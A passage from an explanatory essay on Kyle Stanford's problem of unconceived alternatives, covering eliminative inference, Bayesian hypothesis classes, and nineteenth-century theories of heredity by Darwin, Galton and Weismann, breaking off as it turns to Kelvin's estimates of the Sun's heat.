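# The problem of unconceived alternatives: what the history of science suggests about hypotheses that nobody, or no AI, has proposed

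## The argument and the terms it uses

The problem of unconceived alternatives is an argument in the philosophy of science about how far we should believe our best scientific theories. P. Kyle Stanford, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, put it forward in 2001 and developed it in a 2006 book, *Exceeding Our Grasp*. Scientists often accept a theory because it does better than every rival they know of. Stanford argues that in many past cases, nobody had yet thought of the theory that would eventually replace the accepted one, and that scientists today are probably in the same position. Philosophers have since debated what the historical record shows and how much of it applies to the present.

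### Eliminative inference

In what philosophers call eliminative inference, a person accepts a hypothesis after ruling out every rival they have considered, or showing it to be improbable. Suppose a car makes no sound when the driver turns the key, and the mechanic can think of three causes: a flat battery, a dead starter motor, or a corroded cable between them. The battery reads full voltage, and the starter spins when the mechanic wires it directly to a second battery, so the mechanic concludes that the cable is at fault.

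The reliability of the conclusion depends on the list of possible causes as much as on the tests. Many cars have an immobiliser, an electronic lock that cuts the starter circuit when it fails to recognise the key. A mechanic who has never heard of immobilisers can test the battery and starter, read the results correctly, and still replace a good cable. The results wouldn't reveal the mistake, because a faulty immobiliser, like a corroded cable, leaves the battery charged and the starter working. In science, the counterpart of the overlooked immobiliser is what Stanford calls an unconceived alternative, a theory that nobody has yet formulated but that the existing evidence supports about as well as the accepted one.

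Many eliminative inferences are still safe. Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*, gives the example of a murder in a secluded manor with five suspects. If the evidence clears four of them, the fifth did it. We can know, fallibly, that the list of suspects is complete, even though we can always imagine a sixth. Stanford accepts this. His doubts concern subjects where we lack a comparable understanding of the possibilities, such as the constitution of matter or the remote history of the Earth.

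Physicists have ways to make elimination stricter. Smeenk (2026), in *The Nature and Limits of Eliminative Reasoning*, reconstructs how they have tested general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, since the 1960s, using frameworks whose adjustable parameters stand for a whole family of possible theories. Such a family includes far more possibilities than a list of three causes of a silent engine, but somebody still had to choose the parameters. Within one regime, such as the solar system, the tests pick out a best-fitting structure but can't distinguish between fundamental theories that yield similar results there. Tests in other regimes can then help distinguish between them. But the division into regimes comes from the candidate theory itself, and Smeenk finds the reasoning fragile where there are few links between regimes.

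### Stanford's argument

Stanford argues against scientific realism, the view that our best theories are approximately true, including their claims about things we cannot observe. He defends a form of instrumentalism, the view that we can rely on a theory for prediction and action without believing its claims about unobservable things. A realist engineer and an instrumentalist engineer would use the theory of electrons to build the same circuits, but they would disagree about whether to believe its account of what happens inside the wire.

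Stanford (2001), in *Refusing the Devil's Bargain*, argued that unconceived rivals undermine our warrant for current theories so long as the predicament keeps recurring, and the book tied this to eliminative inference. Put together, the argument runs:

1. Scientists often accept their fundamental theories by eliminative inference.
2. Eliminative inference is reliable only when we can be reasonably sure that we considered all the likely, plausible or reasonable alternatives before eliminating all but one.
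3. In virtually every field, past scientists repeatedly failed to conceive of alternatives that the evidence of their day supported about as well as the theory they accepted, and that later scientists came to accept.
4. Present scientists are therefore probably failing in the same way.
5. So we should not believe our present fundamental theories insofar as they rest on eliminative inference.

Stanford calls the step from 3 to 4 the new induction. Premise 2 closely follows the book's wording, which Marshall (2021) reproduces in a seminar handout, *Stanford: Chasing Duhem*. The beliefs Marshall lists as exposed to the argument include that nothing travels faster than light and that spiders and humans share a common ancestor, so the conclusion applies well beyond speculative physics.

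It is less clear how far beyond that the problem extends. Magnus points out that Stanford's 2001 version was not specifically tied to eliminative inference and cast doubt on all our best theories. The book is more careful and allows that the problem may be stronger in some sciences than in others. Yet within a few sentences Stanford describes a challenge to virtually all fundamental theories about remote domains of nature. Magnus thinks that only the restricted version can succeed. Applying that version means asking, for each theory, whether its support really comes from eliminating alternatives and whether the scientists involved had good reason to think their list of alternatives was complete.

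The argument depends mostly on premise 3, because Stanford does not think the bare possibility of a rival is a reason to doubt a theory. As Ruhmkorff (2011) stresses in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, Stanford would not challenge our belief in the best-confirmed theory without evidence that plausible rivals exist. Norton (2026), in *Inductive Skepticism in Scientific Antirealism*, grants that unconceived alternatives might be misleading us but replies that "fallibility is not failure", since the fact that we could be wrong does not mean that we are. This reply defeats an argument from possibility alone, but Stanford makes a claim about how often scientists have been in this position, which can only be answered by looking at the historical record.

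A missed theory has to meet two conditions before it counts in that record. First, the evidence available at the time must have supported it about as well as it supported the theory that scientists accepted. Otherwise they would have been right to reject the missed theory had they thought of it, so their failure to do so made no difference. Second, the theory must be serious. Stanford does not want his argument to depend on the hypothesis that a demon is deceiving us, so he counts a theory as serious if some actual scientific community later accepted it. His main examples come from nineteenth-century theories of heredity, beginning with Darwin's pangenesis.

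Magnus doubts that a theory must have been a serious alternative earlier just because scientists accepted it later. His example is special relativity in 1785. The objects that physicists had observed by then moved too slowly to show relativistic effects, so nobody could have demonstrated that Galileo's equations for relative motion were right and Einstein's wrong. This does not mean that the evidence supported both equally. By the standards of 1785, effects that depend on the ratio of a body's speed to the speed of light would have looked like a sceptical fantasy, and physicists could reasonably have set them aside. If we had to take seriously today every hypothesis that future experience might lead us to accept, we would have to take seriously the hypothesis that we are living in a computer simulation.

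This is a good objection to using later acceptance as the only test. It has less force where the missing theory required no new observations and no ideas foreign to its period, and those cases should count most for Stanford. Even so, the standard is still loose. Dellsén, in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, defines a serious rival as one that working scientists would regard as a genuine, non-sceptical alternative, and admits that this is somewhat vague. Konstantinou (2022), in *Kyle Stanford, "The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives"*, makes a similar complaint about "plausible" and "reasonable" in premise 2, since a realist can fairly ask how close a possibility must be to threaten a conclusion.

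### Artificial rivals and discarded theories

Two older arguments against realism resemble this one. The first is about underdetermination, which occurs when the evidence does not settle what to believe. Kyle Stanford's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a shopping example. If you know that someone spent ten dollars on apples that cost one dollar each and oranges that cost two dollars each, you know that they did not buy six oranges, but not whether they bought one or two.

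For decades philosophers looked for underdetermination in empirical equivalents, which are theories that make the same predictions about everything observable, so that no evidence could decide between them. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen found an example in Newton's physics, which yields the same predictions whether the universe as a whole is at rest or drifting at a constant velocity. André Kukla offered a way to construct an empirical equivalent of any theory T, by supposing that all T's observable consequences are true but T itself is false.

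Stanford thinks neither kind of example should worry a scientist. Kukla's recipe works just as well against any knowledge claim, so it raises the same general skepticism as Descartes' deceiving demon. The Newtonian variants differ only in a claim about absolute velocity for which nobody could have evidence, and a sensible Newtonian can drop that claim and keep the rest of the theory.

The book relies on ordinary rival theories and on what Lawrence Sklar called transient underdetermination, in which present evidence does not decide between theories though later evidence might. For example, the evidence does not decide between the corroded cable and the faulty immobiliser until somebody tries the spare key. A single case like this would do little harm, but Stanford claims that such cases recur. Whenever scientists have to decide whether to believe a theory, he argues, there is probably at least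 one unformulated rival that the existing evidence supports about as well. He cites the succession of theories of motion from Aristotle through Descartes and Newton to the present. He argues that the evidence for each theory, when it was accepted, was also good evidence for the later ones that nobody had yet conceived.

The other related argument is the pessimistic induction, which infers that present theories are probably false because past successful ones were false. Philosophers usually credit it to a 1981 paper by Larry Laudan, "A Confutation of Convergent Realism". Norton reprints Laudan's list of once-successful theories whose central terms, we now believe, refer to nothing. It includes the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the humours of medicine, phlogiston, caloric and the optical ether.

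Laudan's induction generalizes from past theories, while Stanford's generalizes from the scientists who devised them. The difference matters because realists can answer Laudan by saying that today's best theories predict far more, and far more precisely, than the phlogiston theory did. Stanford (2015), in *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science*, argues that the corresponding answer to his own induction is much harder to believe, because it would require today's scientists to be better at exhausting the possibilities than the most ingenious of their predecessors. Magnus adds that there is some fact about how many scientists were alive between 1800 and 1850, but it is unclear whether there is any fact about how many theories people considered in those years, since nobody has a rule for telling where one theory stops and the next begins.

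The conclusions also differ. The conclusion of Laudan's argument, as philosophers usually state it, is that present theories are probably false. Someone who accepts the new induction need only hold that ruling out rival theories has not given us enough reason to believe present theories.

Magnus reports that Anjan Chakravartty has called the new induction a "red herring" that poses no new problem for realists. Magnus disagrees, arguing that unconceived alternatives explain why science falls short where it does, which a list of discarded theories cannot do. But the new induction and the argument from discarded theories share most of their evidence. Whenever a previously unconceived theory replaced an accepted one, the accepted theory turned out to be wrong, so a realist who can explain away those errors has partly answered the new induction too.

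### Duhem, Sklar and van Fraassen

The worry is much older than Stanford's use of it. John Stuart Mill wrote in *A System of Logic* that two conflicting hypotheses sometimes account for all the known phenomena, and that there are probably a thousand more that our minds are not equipped to conceive. The French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem gave the point its classic form early in the twentieth century. His example was Foucault's experiment, which measured the speed of light in air and in water to decide whether light was a stream of particles or a wave. The particle theory implied that light would travel faster in water, but Foucault found that it travels more slowly.

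Duhem argued that even if this refutes the particle theory outright, it does not prove the wave theory. One of two contradictory theorems in geometry must be true, but two hypotheses in physics never form such a strict dilemma. Light may be a swarm of projectiles or a vibration in a medium, but Duhem asked, "is it forbidden to be anything else at all?" His question supports premise 2 of Stanford's argument, though it leaves open how often there really is another possibility.

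Sklar took up that further matter in a 1981 paper, "Do Unborn Hypotheses Have Rights?", and assumed that there are vast numbers of respectable scientific hypotheses we have not yet thought of. Ruhmkorff notes that Stanford criticises Sklar for giving no argument for this assumption. The new induction is Stanford's attempt to supply one.

In *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), van Fraassen raised the problem as an objection to inference to the best explanation, the rule that one should believe whichever available hypothesis best explains the evidence. He argued that the rule can only select among hypotheses that somebody has proposed, so the selection may be "the best of a bad lot". Weighing the evidence can show that one hypothesis is better than its proposed rivals, but to believe it, one must already think the truth is more likely than not to be among the proposed hypotheses.

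Van Fraassen considered several ways of defending that step. One is to claim privilege, a natural talent for hitting on the right range of hypotheses. He saw no basis for this in evolution, which selects for what helped survival in the past and gives no reason to expect a talent for theorizing about quarks. Another is to say that scientists have to choose from the hypotheses they have. They do, but a forced choice is little evidence of belief. A walker trapped on a mountain and almost certain to die of exposure may reasonably leap a crevasse while thinking that she will probably fall.

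*There are No Bad Lots* (2024) considers the claim that inference to the best explanation usually leads from truth to truth, and observes that if it did, the explanations available to us would generally include the true one, a privilege van Fraassen denied. *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* concludes that the most influential replies do not answer the original objection, and that defenders of the rule should look for a more sophisticated version of it. Van Fraassen's objection shows that the extra step needs support, and Stanford adds historical evidence that this support is missing in fundamental science.

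### Proposing and weighing

Probability theory makes the structure of the problem easier to see. Suppose the mechanic assigns each cause a prior, its probability before the tests, and a likelihood, the probability of getting those test results if that cause were the true one. Bayes' rule then gives each cause a posterior, its probability after the evidence has come in:

posterior of a hypothesis = (its prior × its likelihood) ÷ (the sum of prior × likelihood over every hypothesis in the class)

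The hypothesis class is the set of hypotheses to which the reasoner can assign probability. With some invented but reasonable numbers, the mechanic's tests come out like this:

| Cause | Prior | Likelihood of the test results | Posterior with three causes | Posterior with the immobiliser added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat battery | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Dead starter motor | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
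| Corroded cable | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| Faulty immobiliser | not considered | 0.90 | not considered | 0.50 |

The last column gives the immobiliser a prior of 0.10 and scales the other priors down to make room. Confidence in the cable falls from 88% to 45%, although the tests and their results are the same. The cable is still fifteen times as probable as the battery. The mechanic compared the listed causes correctly and was wrong only in being too confident in the cable. Because the posteriors within a class must add up to one, the rule divides all the mechanic's confidence among the listed causes, however poor the list is. Bayesians can reserve some probability for a catch-all hypothesis, which states that every hypothesis formulated so far is false, but they then have to find a likelihood for it.

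So a reasoner has two tasks, proposing hypotheses and weighing them, and can do one well and the other badly. Weighing the three listed causes more carefully would not have added the immobiliser to the list, and a mechanic who had thought of it could still have misjudged the odds. Ruhmkorff similarly suggests that scientists may be better at comparing theories than at generating them. Some AI designs divide the work in the same way. In Scientist AI, a proposal by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, a trained model generates candidate explanations and the system assigns probabilities to them.

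## Three theories of heredity: Darwin, Galton and Weismann

Stanford's main evidence comes from three theories of heredity from the second half of the nineteenth century, by Charles Darwin, his cousin Francis Galton, and the German zoologist August Weismann. All three men thought that tiny particles carry characteristics from parent to child. According to Stanford, each also assumed that the particles had to work in one particular way, because no other way had occurred to him, and later biologists accepted a possibility he had missed.

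### Darwin's gemmules

Darwin published his theory, pangenesis, in January 1868, at the end of a two-volume book on domesticated animals and plants. Hodge (2010), in *The Darwin of pangenesis*, describes it as a comprehensive theory of generation, covering growth and every kind of reproduction, sexual or asexual. Darwin wanted one mechanism to explain why children resemble their parents, why a grandparent's trait can reappear after skipping a generation, how some animals regrow a lost limb, and how a piece of begonia leaf can grow into a whole plant. He also wanted it to explain two things he wrongly believed, that parents pass on changes acquired during their own lives, such as the effects of using an organ heavily, and that a female's first mate can influence her later young by other males.

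Acquired changes mattered to Darwin because of his views on variation. *Darwin on Variation and Heredity* (Winther, 2000) traces through his notebooks and books his belief that all variation begins with a change in an organism's surroundings. He thought the change might disturb the reproductive organs, so that the next generation varied, or alter the organism's own body. The botanist Joseph Hooker had suggested to him that organisms might have an inherent tendency to vary, whatever their conditions. Darwin replied in 1862 that domesticated species vary more than wild ones, and that changed conditions especially affect the reproductive organs. Modern biology is closer to Hooker's view, but Darwin understood that view and gave evidence against it, so this was not a failure of imagination.

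To explain how a change in the body could pass to the offspring, Darwin supposed that every cell, at every stage of life, sheds minute particles called gemmules. These spread through the body, multiply by dividing, and collect in the eggs, sperm and buds. In the embryo, a gemmule unites with the partly developed cells that come before it in the order of growth, then grows into a cell of the kind that shed it. Many gemmules are passed on dormant, and when one develops generations later, an ancestor's trait reappears. If a man's arm thickens with work, the thickened parts shed altered gemmules, and his children may have thicker arms.

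In *An Examination of Weismannism* (1893), Romanes counts seven separate assumptions in this theory and reports the analogies Darwin used to defend them. For example, Darwin answered the objection that billions of gemmules could not fit into one egg by saying that a speck of water far too small to see contains billions of molecules. But his main argument was the range of facts that the theory connected. In a February 1868 letter to Hooker, which Winther quotes, he wrote that the idea "would not be worth a rush, if it applied to one case alone". He "fully" believed that cells throw off gemmules because the idea seemed to apply to inheritance, regrowth, metamorphosis and much else.

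### Common causes

Stanford (2006), in *Darwin's Pangenesis and the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, argues that Darwin missed a family of theories in which parent and child resemble each other because of a common cause. In pangenesis, the parent's arm sheds gemmules, which build the child's arm. In a common-cause theory, the parent begins life with hereditary material that directs the growth of the parent's arm, and passes some of that material on to the child, where it directs the growth of a similar arm. The parent's arm itself contributes nothing to the child's.

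Suppose two houses on different streets look alike. A surveyor may have measured the first house and drawn plans for the builder of the second, or two builders may have worked from copies of the same plans. Either would explain the resemblance. But if the first owner had added a porch before the survey, only a second house built from the surveyor's plans would have one too. The original plans might also show an attic that only the second builder built. Similarly, two dark-haired parents can have a red-haired child because each carries a genetic variant that did not show in their own hair.

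The porch corresponds to an acquired characteristic, which makes it harder to say whether the two kinds of theory had equal support in 1868. Both kinds explained the ordinary resemblance between parents and children, and traits that skip a generation, equally well. But Darwin, like most naturalists of his day, believed that offspring sometimes inherit acquired changes. If he had been right, the evidence would have favoured pangenesis. Stanford's case is therefore stronger for someone who doubted reports of such inheritance than for Darwin, who went on collecting them.

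### Galton's rabbits

Galton liked pangenesis and decided to test it. Darwin's *Correspondence with Francis Galton* (1924), edited by the statistician Karl Pearson, follows the work from December 1869. Galton reasoned that if gemmules travel through the body, they should be in the blood. He gave silver-grey rabbits, a breed with reliable colouring, blood from rabbits of other colours. If that blood carried gemmules, some of the silver-greys' later young should have had markings foreign to the breed.

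Galton's first transfusions amounted to 1.25 per cent of a rabbit's weight. He estimated that this was an eighth of its blood, equivalent to the contribution of one great-grandparent of another breed, and thought it too little for a fair test. To transfuse more, he had to stop the blood from clotting, so he removed the fibrin, the protein that forms clots. Some does then failed to conceive after mating with the heavily transfused bucks, and he wondered whether removing the fibrin had also removed the hereditary particles. So he connected the neck arteries of pairs of rabbits, letting whole blood flow from one to the other. He then bred 88 young in 13 litters from seven silver-greys and the seven common rabbits that had shared their blood, and none of the young showed any sign of a change of breed.

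Galton had badly wanted a different result. In the early litters he took hope from a white patch on a nose and later from a white foot, though a breeder told him the nose marking was common in silver-greys. But in March 1871 he told the Royal Society that pangenesis, "pure and simple, as I have interpreted it, is incorrect". He thought the hereditary elements might reside in the sexual glands and take only nourishment from the blood, or that gemmules might enter the blood but soon die there.

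Darwin answered in the journal *Nature* that he had "not said one word about the blood". He pointed out that plants and the simplest animals have no blood but still inherit characteristics, so gemmules must have some other way of spreading, perhaps from cell to cell. He called Galton's conclusion a little hasty. Galton replied that Darwin had written of gemmules that "circulate freely", which any reader would take to mean in the blood. He compared himself to an animal that hears its leader's cry and runs down to the plain to look for a hyena, only to learn that the cry meant a leopard in the trees.

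Darwin's reply is open to suspicion, because Galton had been sending him reports of the rabbits for over a year. Darwin's letters from those months are lost, but Pearson argues that Galton's letters and paper make no sense if Darwin had ever warned him that gemmules need not be in the blood. Darwin admitted that he had not thought hard enough when he first heard of the experiments. Yet his point about plants was sound. The experiments counted against gemmules in the blood, and he could drop that idea without giving up gemmules altogether. The two men continued the experiments, with Darwin keeping many of the rabbits at his home, and after two more generations the rabbits still showed no sign of mixed breeding. In the 1875 edition of his book, Darwin conceded that he would have expected to find gemmules in the blood, but said that the hypothesis did not require it.

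### The stirp, and Darwin's letters about it

Galton developed his own theory over the same years, in papers of 1872 and 1875. He used the word "stirp" for all the hereditary particles, or germs, in a newly fertilised egg. In his theory, a small portion of them develop and form the body. The rest stay latent, multiply, and supply the eggs or sperm for the next generation. The child therefore grows from particles that did not help form the parent's body.

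This is a common-cause theory, and Galton used it to explain facts that had puzzled him. He suggested that very gifted people often have ordinary children because making the gifted parent used up an unusual number of the relevant germs and left few behind. He thought diseases skip a generation for the same reason, returning once the remaining germs have multiplied again. Animals of a pure breed resemble one another, on his account, because their stirps contain few varieties of germ, so any selection from one is much like any other. He also argued against the free circulation of gemmules. If they drifted through the body, a mother's gemmules would enter her unborn child in large numbers for months. Daughters would pass this excess on to their own children, so people would look much more like their maternal grandmothers than their other grandparents, and they do not.

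The inheritance of acquired changes did not fit this scheme, and Galton mostly doubted the evidence for it. For the few cases he could not dismiss, he kept a limited form of pangenesis as a supplement, allowing that the body occasionally sheds a germ that reaches the reproductive cells.

Galton summarised his view for Darwin in a letter of 3 November 1875. He said that a child's relation to its parent is more like that of a colony's elected government to the home country's government than that of colonists to the nation they came from. The two governments resemble each other because related populations elected them, not because one produced the other. The analogy makes the common-cause idea clear even to someone who had never met it.

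Darwin wrote back the next day that he was "delighted that you stick up for germs", but could hardly form an opinion before seeing the full paper. After reading it, he told Galton on 7 November that it was excessively difficult to understand, and that he could only guess here and there where they differed. He could not work out where Galton thought the gemmules came from in all the sperm that a male produces over his lifetime. In Galton's theory they come from the latent germs, so Darwin had missed a central part of it. Darwin also wrote that new cases had left him with "not a shadow of doubt" that acquired characteristics could be inherited. Three days later he added that a clear-headed member of his family had found the paper just as puzzling, and that he still could not define Galton's "developed", "sterile" and "fertile" germs.

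By 18 December Darwin's son George had explained the theory to him, and this time Darwin sent an objection. When two plants are crossed, every part of the hybrid is usually intermediate between them, down to the hairs on its leaves. The hybrid's buds can then produce millions more intermediate buds without any involvement of the reproductive organs. Darwin concluded that every unit of the hybrid must be hybrid and send out hybrid gemmules.

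The last step does not follow. Every part could be intermediate because every part grew from the same mixed hereditary material, and each bud kept a full set of it. This is roughly what biologists now believe. But Galton could not give this explanation, because in his theory the unused germs went mainly to the reproductive organs, so Darwin had found a real weakness in Galton's version of the idea. Galton had to reply that stray germs of all kinds lodge throughout the body, and that a bud forms where enough different ones happen to meet.

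Galton's reply also contained a remarkable calculation. He imagined that each visible unit of a grey hybrid develops from a fixed number of particles, n, each equally likely to be white or black. The fraction of units with exactly k white particles is then

n! ÷ (k! × (n − k)! × 2ⁿ)

With two particles, a quarter of the units are white, a half grey and a quarter black. With three, an eighth are white, three-eighths light grey, three-eighths dark grey and an eighth black. Galton hoped to count the particles by counting the shades. Hereditary factors combine in the same proportions as the two-particle case when hybrids breed with each other, as Gregor Mendel had worked out for peas in an 1866 paper that had attracted little notice. Galton had written down the arithmetic of modern genetics, but he was using it to explain the tint of a single plant or animal.

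At least for November 1875, the letters are better evidence that Darwin failed to grasp the idea when Galton put it to him than that he failed to conceive of it. By December he understood that they disagreed about whether the whole body sends out gemmules, and he had reasons for his side. Alfred Russel Wallace, who had arrived at natural selection independently, had no trouble grasping Galton's theory, and told him in March 1876 that it was "a decided improvement on Darwin's".

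Romanes goes further, claiming that Darwin already saw continuity of the hereditary material as a logically possible alternative and wanted to exclude it by experiment. As evidence, he says that he discussed the matter at length with Darwin from 1874 and then spent more than five years on experiments under Darwin's guidance, all of which failed. But Romanes was writing eleven years after Darwin's death, when Weismann had made the idea famous, and he wanted to show that Weismann had not been the first to raise it. He may have remembered Darwin's view as clearer than it was. Darwin could also have asked whether acquired changes are inherited without seeing that a theory in which the body contributes nothing could explain everything else. The confusion in his letters of 1875 suggests that he was in something like this position.

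These details matter to Stanford's argument. Frost-Arnold, in *Should a Historically Motivated Anti-Realist Be a Stanfordite?*, argues that a superseded theory cannot support the problem of unconceived alternatives if somebody had already explicitly conceived its successor. Pearson dates the essentials of Galton's idea to 1869, only a year after pangenesis appeared. If that is right, there was only a short period when nobody had conceived a common-cause alternative to pangenesis. Stanford can still say that Darwin already believed in gemmules by then, without having considered the alternative, and that the later letters show how hard he found it to grasp even with help.

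Stanford also thinks that Galton had his own blind spot. Galton assumed that each germ matures into the part of the body it stands for, and does so in the same way whatever surrounds it. Geneticists abandoned both assumptions. A gene does not grow into a nose or a patch of fur, and its effect depends on other genes and on the environment. For example, Himalayan rabbits, one of the breeds Galton used, have dark ears, noses and feet because the enzyme that makes their pigment works only in the cooler parts of the body. If someone shaves a patch of white fur and keeps the skin cold, the fur can grow back dark.

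### Weismann's germ-plasm

Weismann, of the University of Freiburg, separated the body from the hereditary material much more sharply. His 1892 book, which Zou describes in *The Germ-Plasm*, combined his own theoretical work with his analyses of other biologists' experiments. He called the hereditary material the germ-plasm and held that it passes from generation to generation in the reproductive cells, while the body that carries it dies. Romanes explains that Weismann based part of his argument on single-celled organisms, which reproduce by dividing and so need never die. Weismann concluded that in larger organisms only the germ-plasm had kept this potential immortality. He also denied that there was any good evidence that offspring inherit acquired characteristics.

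Winther (2001), in *August Weismann on Germ-Plasm Variation*, shows that Weismann always held that changes in external conditions were necessary to produce variation in the germ-plasm. Weismann agreed with Darwin on this, but thought that the conditions must act on the hereditary material itself and that the body could not pass on its own changes.

Weismann also had to explain development. A fertilised egg is one cell, but its descendants include muscle, nerve and skin. He believed that a cell's hereditary material determines what kind of cell it becomes, so different kinds of cell must contain different material. He concluded that the germ-plasm broke up as the embryo grew, with each division giving the daughter cells different portions, until a muscle cell had only what made it muscle. He also thought that a cell used up its portion as it specialised. In his theory, only the line of cells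 that led to the next generation's eggs and sperm kept a complete supply.

Weismann thought that the body's cells become specialized because each type receives only the hereditary instructions it needs. According to Stanford, he never considered that every cell might have all the instructions and use different ones. Geneticists later found something close to this. Nearly every cell in a body contains the same DNA, and cells differ because different genes are active in them. In 1996 biologists in Scotland produced Dolly the sheep using the nucleus of an udder cell from an adult ewe, which they could not have done if that cell had kept only the instructions for udders.

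This case supports Stanford's argument best of the three. Darwin believed in pangenesis partly because of evidence about acquired characteristics that he thought was good. Weismann argued explicitly that the germ-plasm must break up, and Stanford finds that he thought so because he could see no other way for cells to become different. So he was reasoning by elimination with only one hypothesis to consider. The facts available to him did not favour that hypothesis either. A scrap of begonia leaf can regrow the whole plant, so it seems to have kept more than the instructions for a leaf, and Weismann had to suppose that some body cells carry extra, inactive germ-plasm to make such regrowth possible.

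Buonocore, Margoni and Pero (2023), in *Conceiving the Inconceivable*, consider whether scientists could have conceived at the time of the alternatives they missed. In Weismann's case, the chemistry of switching genes on and off was certainly out of reach in 1892. But he didn't need that chemistry to think that each cell keeps all the hereditary material and uses only part of it, just as Galton needed no new observations to arrive at the stirp.

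In a review of Stanford's book, the philosopher Ioannis Votsis objects that this sets the standard for a rival too low. Stanford himself says that no evidence was available about the parts these men failed to imagine. Votsis replies that if two ideas count as equally well supported when nothing supports either of them, rivals are far too easy to find. The objection is fair but limited, since accepting it also means accepting that Weismann had no evidence for a claim he thought unavoidable. It does weaken any inference from Weismann's case to theories that have a great deal of specific evidence behind them.

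Weismann did have one striking success, his prediction that eggs and sperm must form through a division that halves the hereditary material, since otherwise the amount would double in every generation. Stanford uses this against realists who treat successful new predictions as a mark of truth. Votsis answers that the Belgian biologist Edouard van Beneden had already described such a division, and that Stanford relies on Weismann's own word that he made the prediction before he knew of van Beneden's work. The argument for halving also depends on two parents contributing material to one egg, not on the germ-plasm breaking up in the body. A realist can therefore credit the success to the part of the theory that survived.

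### How far biologists accepted pangenesis

Stanford's argument concerns theories that scientists accepted, and it is doubtful that they ever accepted pangenesis. Novick and Scholl, in *Presume It Not*, agree with Stanford that Darwin was convinced and that he missed the common-cause alternative, but they deny that biologists in general shared his conviction. Darwin publicly called the theory a "provisional hypothesis", but within weeks of publication he told Hooker privately that if pangenesis was "now stillborn" it would one day reappear with another father and another name. The letter is good evidence of both his confidence and the theory's poor reception.

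Novick and Scholl examine two critics whom Darwin respected. The English writer George Henry Lewes granted in 1868 that pangenesis grouped the facts better than any earlier attempt. But he said that natural selection added one inference to known facts about variation and the struggle to survive, whereas in pangenesis "all its elements are inferences". The Italian botanist Federico Delpino objected that nobody had shown that gemmules exist, that they attract one another, that they unite with developing cells in the right order, or that they multiply by dividing. Lewes was a physicalist and Delpino a vitalist, so they disagreed about what life is, but both complained that pangenesis rested on unproven assumptions.

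Novick and Scholl call the standard behind that complaint the *vera causa* ideal, from the Latin for "true cause". Under this ideal, anyone who proposes a cause must show that it exists, that it can produce the effect, and that it did produce the effect in the case at hand. Explanatory power may help to show the third but cannot establish the first two. Galton's rabbit experiments fit this ideal well, since he was testing whether something in the blood could alter the offspring, whatever else pangenesis might explain.

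Novick and Scholl's best example of the standard comes from fruit flies. By 1903 the American biologist Walter Sutton had shown that chromosomes could account for many of Mendel's results, but the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan and others did not accept the chromosome theory for years. Morgan's colleague Calvin Bridges then studied an exception to the usual pattern of inheritance. When white-eyed females mate with red-eyed males, the daughters normally have red eyes and the sons white, but a few daughters have white eyes and a few sons red. Bridges proposed that a mother's two X chromosomes sometimes fail to separate, so that one egg receives both and another receives none. Microscopy confirmed that the exceptional daughters had two X chromosomes and a Y. Since the unusual eggs came from the same parents as the ordinary ones and differed only in the X, Bridges could conclude that the X chromosome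 carries the genes for these traits. Novick and Scholl think this explains why geneticists treated his result as decisive, even though it was only one more item on a long list of things that chromosomes explained.

Stanford can reply that Lewes and Delpino, in declining to believe in gemmules, took the very attitude he recommends towards theories of this kind. Novick and Scholl accept this, and suggest that his argument may undermine roughly the theories that biologists already decline to believe. Stanford can also reply that their evidence about the nineteenth century is fairly thin. Lewes and Delpino were able critics, but they show only that some biologists applied a strict standard to pangenesis. For Weismann's theory, Novick and Scholl quote the geneticist Arend Hagedoorn, who criticised it on similar grounds in 1911. By then Mendel's work had been rediscovered and biologists had something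 better to compare Weismann's theory with, so Hagedoorn's criticism is little evidence of how many of them believed it in the 1890s.

A more serious difficulty is that the stricter standard also requires ruling out alternatives. In 1944 Oswald Avery and colleagues reported that an extract of DNA could turn a harmless strain of bacteria into one that forms a protective capsule, and that the change was hereditary. Sceptics suspected that a trace of protein in the extract was responsible. Avery's laboratory eventually reduced the protein to 0.02 per cent or less, but at a meeting in 1954 one participant suggested that the DNA might merely be protecting the protein that caused the change. The cell biologist Daniel Mazia had warned in 1952 that biologists were "scarcely in a position to formulate the alternatives", which could also summarise Stanford's argument.

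Novick and Scholl reply that the possibilities were much narrower by then. Whatever caused the change had to be in the extract, follow the DNA closely, and lose its power when an enzyme destroyed the DNA, and experimenters know how to look for a contaminant like that. The extract would also go on transforming bacteria even if everyone was wrong about how. Their argument seems right for causes that biologists can isolate and manipulate. It is weaker for accounts of the mechanism, which is where Darwin and Weismann went wrong, and it doesn't help in subjects where nobody can do such experiments.

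If Novick and Scholl are right about how pangenesis was received, the episode shows only that a great scientist came to believe a theory too easily while his colleagues did not. Wallace's quick approval of the stirp is slight evidence for a separate claim, that a community can think of what one person misses. Weismann's case still supports Stanford's argument better than Darwin's does. Weismann was a capable biologist who started from the facts, took a step that seemed to him unavoidable, and reached a conclusion that later biologists rejected. A history of this kind can establish that such a failure happened and how.

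These three cases cannot show how often scientists fail to conceive of serious alternatives. To estimate that, Stanford would also need the theories that scientists accepted by elimination and that have faced no serious rival since. Someone looking for missed alternatives would not have collected those. Votsis considers three theories too small a sample to support an induction about science as a whole. The sample is in effect even smaller, because Galton built his theory from Darwin's hereditary particles, and all three men worked on the same problem when nobody could observe the hereditary material at work.

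## The Sun's heat and Mercury's orbit: physicists with incomplete lists of causes

In the heredity cases, historians must infer from a biologist's writings which possibilities had occurred to him. Two problems in nineteenth-century physics require less guesswork. William Thomson, the Glasgow physicist who later became Lord Kelvin, listed the possible sources of the Sun's heat and calculated how long each could last. Astronomers proposed several explanations for the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, most of them specific enough for others to check. In both cases, nobody had yet thought of the explanation that physicists accept today.

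### The Sun's heat

Others had measured how much heat the Sun gives out, and in an 1862 magazine article Kelvin asked what could supply it and for how long. He could easily rule out burning, because even the most energetic chemical reaction known, in a mass as great as the Sun's, would supply only about 3,000 years of heat. Croll, in *On the Probable Origin and Age of the Sun* (1877), similarly calculated that a Sun made of coal would burn up in less than 5,000 years.

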